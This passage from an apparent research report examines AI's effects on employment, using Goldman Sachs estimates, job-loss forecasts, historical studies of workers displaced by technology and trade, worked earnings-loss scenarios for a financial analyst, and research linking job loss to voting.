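Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, reports a model-based estimate from Goldman that doesn't rely on what companies admit. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was removing about 11,000 jobs a month, after subtracting the jobs it created. The estimate had been 16,000 two months earlier, and it fell mostly because of data-center construction. The net figure understates the loss of office jobs because it subtracts new construction jobs, which do little for a dismissed analyst in another state.

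### A labour market with little hiring and little firing

The wider labour market shows no wave of layoffs. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that layoffs in September ran at 1% of payrolls, and that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Hiring was also weak. *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, though unemployment fell to 4%.

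Unemployment has not risen faster among exposed workers either. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Goldman's economists do think AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an August report from the bank that described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

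In its November 2026 outlook, Goldman expects this market of low hiring and low firing to last through 2027, mainly because firms tend to automate during recessions and it does not forecast one for that year. It expects AI displacement to have a larger effect in later years. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the evidence that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs gathered. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. In an occupation of 100,000 people, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore remove another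 12,000 jobs.

The pattern comes from only four recessions, and Chinese imports were also removing some of the same factory jobs after 2001. But it fits Hershbein and Kahn's finding that the Great Recession sped up a change in technology. If the pattern holds, low layoffs in 2026 are weak evidence of what would happen in a downturn. AI layoffs would also come when unemployment is high, which is when displaced workers lose far more.

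### Forecasts of what comes next

The leading forecasts measure different things, which makes them look further apart than they are. Lichtenberg's articles cover most of them. Besides those by Amodei and Briggs, the leading forecasts include ones by the consultancy McKinsey, the bank UBS and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually.

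| Forecaster | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years |
| Joseph Briggs, October 2026 | AI displaces up to 9% of workers, and slower hiring lowers employment by another 3% | About a decade |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation, about 7% of employees at the midpoint | By 2035 |
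| UBS, May 2026 | Many people change occupation, with no simple or lasting rise in unemployment | None given |
| Arvind Narayanan | AI is not about to eliminate vast swathes of white-collar work | None given |

Goldman's 9% is about 15 million people, or 1.5 million a year. That is about 17 times the yearly job loss that Autor and colleagues attributed to Chinese imports, but it would add only about 8% to the layoffs that already happen each year. The losses would matter far more if they fell on a few occupations at once. The figure is also uncertain. In August 2025 the bank's estimate was 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, and in June Briggs described these people as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", some of whom might never be out of work.

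Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030. A year and a half after he made it, unemployment is 4%, and the 11% fall among the youngest exposed workers is far short of the half he predicted. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that it is hard to see any movement towards that outcome.

But most of the employment data predate the spread of AI agents, which can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In ratings by Dominski and colleagues, the first chatbots scored at least 50 out of 100 on 8% of work tasks, and agents did so on 41%. They date the spread of agents at work to January 2026, and both their data and the Stanford data end in June. The lack of job losses so far is therefore mostly evidence about chatbots, and weak evidence against a forecast based on agents.

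How many people firms employ depends on more than what AI can do. Only about 25% of American workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau. Hanania lists reasons a manager might keep staff whose work AI could do, such as wanting loyal allies, someone to share the blame, or people to boss around. Narayanan expects the work to shift towards checking and supervising what AI produces. These are good reasons to expect delay, but weaker reasons to expect no change, because a new competitor can start without the extra staff.

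Employment depends more on demand for the product. Amodei has since pointed out that if AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%. Each person could then produce ten times as much, so employment would stay level only if customers wanted ten times as much. That is conceivable for software, since cheaper programs might have many new uses, but hard to imagine for insurance claims, since cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents.

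*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates an economy of 300 workers and 25 firms, with AI systems as extra job applicants who cost 70% of a human wage. In the simulation, AI's effect on unemployment depended on how much sales grew when prices fell. AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when a 1% price cut raised sales by 1.5%, but only 0.7 points when the same cut raised sales by 4%. In one version, AI cost as much as a person, so firms had no reason to dismiss anyone, but unemployment still rose by 9.2 points because AI filled vacancies that people would otherwise have taken. The numbers are artificial and don't predict what will happen in the real economy.

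Amodei's forecast could come true in the same way. Entry-level jobs turn over quickly, so employers could remove half of them within a few years mainly by not replacing people who leave or are promoted. That would greatly harm people starting their careers but displace few workers.

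## Would displaced white-collar workers lose as much?

When earlier technologies displaced American workers, graduates lost about half as much in earnings as other displaced workers, largely because they could move into analytical jobs that computers had made more valuable. AI can now do much of that analytical work, so the losses of displaced white-collar workers would depend more on what happens to the jobs they would move into than on their degrees and savings.

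### The Goldman Sachs study

The most relevant American evidence comes from two Goldman Sachs economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they used long-running government surveys to follow more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most. They compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs in other occupations and people who were never displaced.

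Over the ten years after a job loss, real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less for workers displaced by technology than for workers who were never displaced, and 5 points less than for other displaced workers. For example, if a worker earning $50,000 kept her job and her real earnings grew 20% over the decade, she would end up earning $60,000. A similar worker displaced by technology would earn about $55,000, and one who lost her job for another reason about $57,500.

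Workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find new jobs than other displaced workers. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that the technology-displaced workers started their new jobs with real pay more than 3% lower than before, while the others took hardly any cut. Mei and Rindels attribute this to occupational downgrading, because the new jobs tended to be more routine and to require less analytical and interpersonal skill. Braxton and Taska's study of changing computer skills is consistent with this.

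These losses are smaller than the 15% to 20% losses found in studies of mass layoffs, which lasted for decades. Tenure probably explains part of the difference. Those studies covered long-serving workers, while Goldman's sample includes people with short tenures, who recovered better.

Among workers displaced by technology, young workers, graduates and people in cities had cumulative losses about half as large as those of other workers. They changed occupation more readily and often moved up into analytical work. Mei and Rindels conclude that fears for new graduates contradict the historical record. But people displaced between 25 and 35 built up less wealth, mainly because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

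Workers who retrained also did better. Those who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade, and their chance of becoming unemployed again was 10 points lower. The lower risk of unemployment looks like the larger benefit, since the extra wage growth equals only about a fifth of the gap between workers displaced by technology and those never displaced. Even that wage gain may overstate the effect of the courses, because people who enrol are probably more determined, or have better prospects, than people who don't.

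This is good evidence that graduates coped well with the technologies introduced from 1980 to the 2010s. Those technologies mostly replaced routine work and raised demand for people who could interpret what computers produced. A graduate who lost a job processing orders could become an analyst. If AI replaces the analyst, it isn't obvious what better job they could move into.

### Savings, skills and other means of adapting

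A different argument for smaller losses starts from what exposed workers have to fall back on. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 96% of the American workforce, on four things:

- the savings and other liquid assets of a typical worker, after subtracting unsecured debts
- how well the occupation's skills transfer to other occupations
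- how densely packed with jobs the areas are where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They averaged the four scores and ranked the occupations. A score of 75% means that workers in that occupation have more capacity to adapt than three-quarters of American workers. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt (the correlation is 0.5). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, and 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, are in the bottom quarter for capacity.

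| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30% | 229,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

Workers with high scores can still lose a lot of earnings, because the score weights its four components equally, regardless of how much each affects later pay. Savings, the component most closely linked to AI exposure, help displaced workers keep up with mortgage payments but seem to do little to raise their next salary. In one of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't meaningfully raise their new wages.

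The measure of transferable skills has a different weakness. For occupation i, it is

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

where Eⱼ is the number of jobs in another occupation j, gⱼ is the government's projection of how much that number will grow over ten years, and sᵢⱼ is how similar the two occupations' skills are. Suppose an analyst could move to two occupations with a million jobs each. One is very similar to hers (0.9) and is due to shrink by 20%, while the other is quite different (0.3) and is due to grow by 20%. Her score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.54. If neither occupation were changing, it would be 0.60. A forecast that her best alternative will lose a fifth of its jobs therefore barely affects her score. If AI shrinks the analyst's occupation and its nearest neighbours much faster than the government projects, the measure will badly overstate her options.

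Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that if AI made whole sets of skills redundant across many occupations, people with transferable skills might lose much of their advantage.

### Why office workers may have more to lose

In Austria, white-collar workers lost far more than manual workers when their employers closed. In *Does the color of the collar matter?*, Schwerdt, Ichino and colleagues (2010) used social security records for people aged 35 to 50 whose plants shut between 1982 and 1988. They matched 5,570 of them to about 30,000 workers at surviving firms who had the same sex, age, province, industry and recent employment history, and similar past pay. Because Austrian law classified every worker as white-collar or blue-collar, they were unlikely to put people in the wrong group.

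| Effect of a plant closure | White-collar | Blue-collar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job, years 1–5 | −23.1 points | −14.9 points |
| Chance of having a job, years 6–10 | −13.7 points | −4.6 points |
| Daily pay of those in work, years 1–5 | −7.9 log points | −2.3 log points |
| Daily pay of those in work, years 6–10 | −7.8 log points | −0.6 log points |

Blue-collar workers had nearly caught up by the second five years. White-collar workers' pay hadn't recovered at all.

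Schwerdt and colleagues think the most likely reason is that office careers depend more on a single employer. Office workers get to know one firm's systems and clients, and many accept modest pay early on in return for promotions later. Someone who loses such a job at 45 has already accepted the modest pay but misses the later promotions. A manual worker whose pay depends on output can more easily earn the same elsewhere. Strong unions probably don't explain the gap, because Austrian blue-collar workers were at least as well organised.

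An older American study by Podgursky and Swaim found instead that white-collar workers lost less. But it compared each person's pay before and after the job loss, without a comparison group. In Austria, even among workers who kept their jobs, blue-collar pay fell behind white-collar pay by about 4 log points in the later years. Without a comparison group, that slower growth is counted as part of the loss from displacement, which makes blue-collar losses look too large.

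Studies are just as divided on whether more educated workers lose more. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study by Braga in which wages fell 20% for displaced workers with bachelor's degrees and 3% for those who hadn't finished high school. They also cite a large Swedish study by Athey and colleagues in which more educated workers lost less. Goldman's result for graduates agrees with the Swedish study.

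Tenure may explain some of this conflict. A degree helps someone find another job, but long service at one employer can raise pay above what the next employer will match. A young graduate has the degree without the long service, which would fit Goldman's findings, and a 48-year-old department head has both. If that is right, experienced office workers could lose heavily even though graduates on average do fairly well. The Austrian evidence is also old, and it comes from closures that happened when demand for office work in general had not changed. Workers displaced by AI would lose their employer and also face lower demand for office work.

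### Where people go when their occupation shrinks

Workers leaving declining occupations often move to other declining ones. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers in declining occupations highly exposed to AI are 5.2 times more likely to move to another declining occupation than to a growing one, and that nearly 70% move down or sideways. Both figures need careful interpretation.

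Song and colleagues used a government survey from 2018 to 2024 that asks people whether their current job is the same as their longest job in the previous year. They labeled each occupation as growing, stable or declining based on official ten-year projections. Their sample includes everyone who changed occupation, whether they were laid off, quit for something better or won a promotion, so the results don't measure what happens to displaced workers specifically.

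The 5.2 is a ratio of odds from a statistical model that adjusts for the number of jobs in each occupation and for workers' characteristics. The unadjusted difference is much smaller. Of every 100 people who left a declining occupation for a different one, 38 went to another declining occupation, 34 to a stable one and 28 to a growing one, so declining occupations were about 1.4 times as common a destination as growing ones. The same model gives a ratio of about 3.5 for workers leaving stable occupations, so most of the pattern is not specific to people whose own occupation is declining. Growing occupations may be harder for anyone to enter, for instance because many require a particular qualification.

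The 70% estimate covers only white workers aged 35 to 56, with no more than a high-school diploma, who moved from one declining occupation to another. It counts every move except those to an occupation whose median pay is at least 5% higher. Among all comparable workers who left declining occupations, 41% moved to an occupation with median pay at least 5% higher, compared with 34% of those who left stable occupations and 31% of those who left growing ones. Declining occupations pay less to begin with, so people who leave them have more room to rise.

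Workers who enter a declining occupation have about a 25% chance of moving up, compared with about 34% for those who enter other occupations. The survey probably understates the problem for workers laid off because of AI, since it includes people who chose when to leave, and they can usually hold out for a better job.

Chatbots may already be shrinking the call-centre workforce. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In middle-income countries, it grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

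Better-paid office jobs are therefore available in those countries, but few call-centre workers get them. Of those who moved, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data work, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. As in the American survey, many of these workers may have left by choice. The decline also isn't universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing is still expanding in the Philippines, where it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025.

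Alternatives matter even to people who never lose their jobs. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, estimated how much worse off each Swedish worker would be in their best alternative occupation. Workers in routine jobs who had good alternatives tended to leave, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in non-routine work. Those with poor alternatives mostly stayed, and their wages fell behind. An analyst who specializes in one type of insurance policy may also have poor alternatives, whatever her education.

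### When similar occupations shrink together

An office worker can usually move most easily to an occupation that AI threatens just as much as her own. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, gives the example of a data analyst, who can most easily move into financial analysis or market research. Management would be safer, but it draws less on what she knows.

Fan built a model to estimate how much this matters. In the model, each worker is more productive in some occupations than others and chooses the one that would pay them most. People who are good at one cognitive job tend to be good at others, and the same is true of manual jobs and jobs that depend on dealing with people. Fan estimated the strength of these links from how pay and employment in 306 occupations responded to automation between 1980 and 2010.

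The results describe how readily workers move when relative pay changes. Between occupations that depend on different skills, the elasticity θ is 1.10, meaning that a 1% fall in one occupation's relative pay lowers its relative employment by about 1.1%. Between occupations that depend on the same skill, it is

θ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is how closely a worker's productivity in one occupation tracks their productivity in the other. For cognitive work ρ is 0.77, which gives 1.10 / 0.23, or about 4.8. For manual work ρ is 0.48, which gives about 2.1.

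On these estimates, office workers are more mobile than factory workers were, which should reduce their losses. But most of the extra mobility is between cognitive occupations. Fan had ChatGPT rate how feasible it would be for AI to do each of 19,200 work tasks, and the exposed tasks are concentrated in those same occupations. The data analyst's mobility within cognitive work, estimated at 4.8, helps her little if pay is also falling in financial analysis and market research. To escape the cuts, she would have to move into work that depends on other skills, where the estimate is 1.1.

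Fan estimates that changing occupation recovered only about 20% of the wages workers lost to past automation, compared with 30% in a standard model that ignores skill similarity. If automation cut an occupation's pay by $10,000, its workers would have recovered about $2,000 on average by switching occupations.

The speed of the change also makes a large difference. Automation spread gradually from 1985, and movement between occupations eventually absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand. Fan also simulated AI reaching the same scale by 2030. In that simulation, movement absorbed less than a third of the shock at first, and the rest caused sharp falls in pay.

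The model is more useful for explaining how a trap would work than for predicting how severe it would be. It deals with average pay in each occupation, not with what happens to people after they are dismissed, and its accuracy is limited by that of ChatGPT's ratings of what AI can do. High exposure to AI also doesn't always mean falling demand. Song and colleagues point out that statisticians and information security analysts are highly exposed, yet the government expects both occupations to grow.

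### Telephone operators and Swedish workers

Technology has eliminated large white-collar occupations before. In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T mechanised exchanges serving more than half of its network. Once a city's exchanges switched over, callers could dial numbers themselves, and the city's operators lost most of their work almost at once.

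*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records and thousands of newspaper reports to compare cities that adopted mechanical telephone switching at different times. After a city adopted it, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs made up only about 2% of young women's employment, but turnover was so high that the change may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of some age groups.

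Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to track existing operators, including those whose names changed when they married. They compared operators with very similar working women, in cities that mechanised and cities that didn't. Ten years later, operators in the mechanised cities were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working.

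Young women who came of working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as earlier groups, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that their wages fell. Many became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had never employed any, while others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. New jobs replaced the lost ones more slowly in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

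In Sweden, the losses from occupational decline were small. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed about 877,000 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States later fell by at least a quarter. By 2013, people who started in those occupations had earned 2% to 5% less in total than similar people who started in other occupations. The losses were much the same whether or not technology caused the decline.

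Like the trade estimates, these averages include many people who never lost a job. If one in five workers had been displaced and nobody else had lost anything, an average loss of 5% would mean that displaced workers lost 25% on average. Still, the low average means that most people in a shrinking occupation lost little. Edin and colleagues think that slow decline made this possible, since employers could let people retire, hire fewer replacements and give others time to find new work. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may also have helped, although an earlier version of the study found similarly small losses in the United States, with less precise estimates.

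In the Swedish study, Edin and colleagues found that workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay lost 8% to 11% of their earnings, far more than the average. In theory, the best-paid workers might have more to lose. Suppose that demand for typists collapses and typists can become cashiers. The worst typists would probably be poor cashiers too, or they would have been cashiers already, so they lose little by switching. The best typists give up an exceptional talent, and few of them will be exceptional cashiers. The most likely explanation for the Swedish result is that able people find new work faster, and that this outweighs the loss from no longer using their old skills.

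That result may not hold for lawyers or financial analysts. Edin and colleagues note that the declines they studied mostly did not affect the most skilled occupations. Professionals could lose more than typists did, because they have spent years on training that is worth little outside their field, and some earn more than their skills alone would command.

In both countries, displaced telephone operators had other jobs they could move into. Demand for typists was rising, and the switchboard equipment that replaced the operators couldn't type letters. A single AI system can do both kinds of work, answering calls and writing letters.

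### An analyst on $100,000

The studies imply very different losses for the same person, such as a 40-year-old financial analyst with a degree who lives in a large city and earns $100,000. This comparison assumes that her pay would have stayed at $100,000 after inflation if she had kept her job, and it counts later earnings the same as earlier ones.

- **Mild:** she loses half as much as the average worker whom technology displaced, as Goldman found for graduates and city dwellers.
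- **Middle:** she loses as much as that average worker, so she earns 10% less than if she had kept her job.
- **Severe:** she does as badly as the Austrian white-collar workers. In the first five years she works 23.1% less of the time, and is paid 7.9 log points less when she does. Her expected earnings are (1 − 0.231) × e^(−0.079), or 71% of what they would have been. In the next five years they are 80%.

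| Case | Loss per year, years 1–5 | Loss per year, years 6–10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (Goldman, graduates) | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Middle (Goldman, average) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Severe (Schwerdt and colleagues) | $28,900 | $20,200 | $246,000 |

The mild and middle cases assume the gap opens at once and stays the same. Goldman's published figure describes earnings growth over the whole decade, so if the gap opened gradually, both totals would roughly halve. The severe case assumes she would otherwise have worked for the full ten years. The same calculation for an Austrian blue-collar worker on the same pay gives about $110,000.

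In the middle case, the analyst loses one year's pay, about what Davis and von Wachter estimate long-serving American men lost when they were displaced with unemployment below 5%. In the severe case, she loses nearly two and a half years' pay, which is closer to what those men lost when unemployment was 8% or more. The match is only approximate because their estimates cover 20 years and give less weight to later losses.

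An analyst whose skills are in demand at other firms would probably fall between the mild and middle cases. She would move towards the severe case if she had spent 15 years at one employer, or if she lost her job in a recession. Goldman found that workers displaced by technology spent longer unemployed than other displaced workers, and that a recession widened this gap by about three weeks. A recession also raised their risk of losing work again and of leaving the labour force, relative to other displaced workers, by about 5 percentage points each.

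### If AI can also do the fallback jobs

All these estimates come from periods when the technology that displaced workers did not threaten most of the jobs they moved into. In the middle case, the analyst finds a new job at $90,000. If AI then lowered pay in that occupation by 15%, she would earn $76,500, and her loss would rise from $10,000 to $23,500 a year, or $235,000 over ten years. That is almost as much as in the severe case, even though she found work quickly and took only a small initial pay cut.

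An event study would miss most of this if AI also lowered the pay of the analysts who kept their jobs. If their pay also fell by 15%, to $85,000, her measured loss would be only $8,500, less than the $10,000 she lost at first. To measure the full effect, researchers would also need to compare exposed occupations as a group with the rest of the economy.

Displacement could also affect workers in jobs where AI does little of the work, such as childcare. Manning and Aguirre suggest that if many displaced clerical workers went into childcare, the extra applicants could worsen conditions there.

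Choosing what to retrain for also becomes harder. According to Wallace, the workers in Goldman's study who retrained tended to move into jobs that required more advanced skills and more computer use. A claims analyst who retrained in data analysis would follow that pattern, but AI might affect her new occupation two years later. Retraining as a nurse would reduce that risk, but Fan's estimates suggest that few people make such a move for a modest difference in pay.

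AI could create new kinds of office work, as the spread of secretaries into new industries did in the 1920s and 1930s, and nobody in 1920 could have listed those jobs. But the older operators didn't get most of the benefit. Even if AI eventually creates plenty of good jobs, a displaced analyst in her fifties may not get one.

### People whom nobody hired

Graduates who never get the job have no former salary and no former colleagues who stayed, so their losses have to be measured against something else. This matters because AI's clearest effect so far may be on hiring, as the Stanford payroll study found.

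The closest precedent is graduating in a recession. Researchers compare people who started work in bad years with similar people who started in good years, at the same point in their careers. Manning and Aguirre cite two such studies, by Kahn and by Oreopoulos and colleagues, as evidence that people who start work in a recession can earn less for years afterwards. A poor first job matters partly because people learn a lot in their early jobs and later employers look at their work history.

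An estimate of AI's effect on graduates' pay would be better if it compared fields of study as well as graduation years, because interest rates and much else also change from year to year. Suppose that, three years after leaving college, accounting graduates of 2021 earned $62,000 and those of 2026 earned $57,000, after inflation, while the same measure for nursing graduates rose from $70,000 to $72,000. Accounting graduates' pay fell by $5,000, but it would have risen by $2,000 if it had changed as nurses' did, so the estimated loss is $7,000 a year. Part of that could still be due to something other than AI that affected only accountants.

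People who were never hired may lose less than people who were dismissed. They have no seniority to give up and no mortgage based on an analyst's salary, and they can choose a different field before spending years in this one. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators mostly found other work, while the operators themselves often didn't. Young men who lose their jobs also tend to recover part of their lost earnings. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which such men earned 18.3% less than expected at first and 9.1% less after five years.

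After a recession, though, employers start hiring juniors again. If AI permanently removes the junior jobs in which accountants and lawyers learn their trade, later graduates will face the same problem, and those who already missed out may never get another chance. Research on recessions would then understate the loss. Over a 40-year career, the accounting graduate's loss of $7,000 a year would also add up to $280,000, more than the analyst loses over ten years in the severe case.

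## How job loss changes political behaviour

Researchers measure turnout, votes against the governing party, radical voting and policy preferences separately, because job loss can raise one and lower another. Suppose the claims analyst used to vote in every election, usually for the party in government. After losing her job, she might stop voting, switch to the main opposition party to punish the government, or switch to a radical party she would once have ruled out. Or she might vote as before but want higher unemployment benefits or a limit on AI in insurance. If most laid-off analysts stop voting, the government loses some votes, but no party has much reason to offer them new policies.

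Other people may also react to a worker's layoff. Her former colleagues may fear that they are next, and the owner of the café opposite the office may lose customers. These people far outnumber displaced workers, so small changes in their votes can matter more than large changes among the displaced.

Most research on radical voting is about radical right parties. Dehdari (2025), in *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors*, notes that these parties differ in many ways but nearly all strongly oppose immigration. A vote for one of them is a sign of discontent, but it doesn't show what the voter blames for their losses.

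### Elections in places hit by Chinese imports

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used exposure to Chinese imports, measured much as in the studies of local jobs, to explain U.S. House elections. The table compares a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Difference in the change from 2002 to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | +2.6 percentage points |
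| Chance of electing a Republican | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the two-party vote | −0.5 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Donations from left-wing donors | about +35% |
| Donations from right-wing donors | about +23% |

Republicans won more seats without winning more votes, apparently because they gained in close districts and lost ground in safe ones. Suppose their share falls from 65% to 62% in a safe Republican seat and from 30% to 29% in a safe Democratic one, but rises from 49% to 52% in a close seat. Their average share falls slightly, but they win two of the three seats instead of one. The estimates for each type of district are imprecise, so this explanation is tentative.

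The reaction also came late. The China shock was almost complete by 2008, but it had little effect on which party won House seats until 2010, when many candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, entered Congress. The Republican advantage then lasted until at least 2016. If AI displacement followed the same pattern, calm elections in its first few years would be weak evidence about later ones.

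Exposure to imports helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority. In the other counties, the more exposed districts became about 21 percentage points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat between 2002 and 2016. Moderate Democrats lost in both groups of counties. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way makes false positives more likely, and they call their overall evidence strong but not definitive.

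In presidential elections the effect was small. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share rose by about one point more in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th. But one point can decide a close election. In a related note, the same researchers calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency, if the China shock had been half as large. They assumed that imports affected the result only through local vote shares.

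The evidence is mixed on whether voters punish incumbents for import competition. Autor and colleagues cite two studies in which voters did, and one by James Feigenbaum and Andy Hall in which members of Congress from exposed districts were no more likely to lose their seats, at least up to the 2008 election. But those members did vote for more protectionist trade bills, years before the membership of Congress changed. The shift in votes was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones.

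### Nationalist voting in Western Europe

In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 elections in 15 European countries between 1988 and 2007. For each region, they calculated how much Chinese imports per worker had grown in the two years before an election. They used Chinese exports to the United States to separate the effect of Chinese supply from that of local demand. They compared districts within the same country and election, so a national scandal or an unpopular prime minister couldn't explain the differences.

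An extra €50 of imports per worker, roughly the gap between regions at the 25th and 75th percentiles, raised the radical right's share of the vote by about 0.7 percentage points. Its average share was 5%, so the effect is fairly large for these parties but small for the election as a whole. Districts more exposed to imports also moved towards nationalist and right-wing parties more generally.

Colantone and Stanig repeated the analysis with about 60,000 survey responses. They estimated that the same €50 raised a person's chance of having voted for the radical right by only about 0.2 points. Service workers and public employees, whose jobs don't compete with Chinese factories, were affected about as much as everyone else. The estimate for unemployed people was higher, but too imprecise to distinguish from the others.

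### Why a regional result can't identify the voters who changed

Regional studies can't show whether displaced workers changed their votes, even when they measure the effect on the region correctly. In a hypothetical county with 10,000 registered voters, 500 lose their jobs. Turnout among those 500 falls by 10 points, a loss of 50 votes. Turnout among the other 9,500 rises by 3 points because they are worried about the county, which adds 285 votes. Overall turnout rises by 2.35 points, close to what Autor and colleagues found, even though the people who lost their jobs became less likely to vote.

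A rise in support for the radical right could come from displaced workers, colleagues who kept their jobs, shopkeepers, or younger people who never found factory work, so vote totals can mislead about how losing a job affects voting. The survey results in Europe suggest that whole communities reacted, not only people who lost jobs. But Colantone and Stanig measured imports by region, not by each respondent's employer, so their survey doesn't isolate displaced workers either.

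If communities do react together, AI's political effect may depend on how geographically concentrated the job losses are. Autor and colleagues think trade had such strong political effects because its harm fell on an identifiable group in particular towns. Insurance analysts spread across fifty cities might lose as much income as the workers of one furniture town without their neighbours noticing.

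### Layoff notices in Sweden

In *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties*, Dehdari linked layoff notices to Swedish election results. Each notice given to a low-skilled worker born in Sweden added, on average, between 0.17 and 0.45 votes for the Sweden Democrats, the country's radical-right party. The relationship was stronger in areas with many low-skilled immigrants, which fits the theory that people who feel insecure at work fear additional competition for jobs.

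The estimate comes from election results, so some of the extra votes for the Sweden Democrats could have come from the partners, neighbours or colleagues of people who got a notice. It doesn't mean that 17% to 45% of those who got a notice switched to the party. In a separate survey, low-skilled people who thought they might lose their jobs were more likely to vote for the party, but Dehdari found no meaningful link among high-skilled people. This is a reason not to apply the Swedish estimate to office workers.

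If AI displaced 1.5 million Americans a year, the upper end of Goldman's forecast, six million people would lose their jobs in one presidential term. If the Swedish rates applied, those losses would shift roughly 1 million to 2.7 million votes, or about 0.7% to 1.7% of the votes cast in 2024. That could decide a close election but would not transform politics. The estimate is probably too high for graduates, and it could be too low if fear spread well beyond the people who lost their jobs.

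In *Economic Losers and Political Winners*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues found that Swedes from groups whose incomes had stagnated and whose jobs had become less secure went into politics themselves and helped build the Sweden Democrats. Studies of voting miss this form of political behaviour. The evidence is descriptive and doesn't prove that economic losses caused them to enter politics. But if professionals are as good at organising as Chakravorti expects, their candidates and campaigners might matter more than their votes.

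### Robots and individual exposure

A worker's current job can be a poor guide to what automation has cost them. Someone who now drives a delivery van may have lost a factory job to a robot, or may never have found one. To allow for this, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread:

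exposureᵢ = (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ × aⱼ) × R

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that someone with person i's characteristics would have worked in occupation j in the earlier labour market, aⱼ is the occupation's automation score (how easily machines can do its work), and R is the pace of robot adoption in the person's country that year. For a man with a 40% chance of being a machine operator (automation score 0.9) and a 60% chance of being a salesman (score 0.5), the part in brackets is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. His overall score doesn't depend on what job he has now, or whether he has one.

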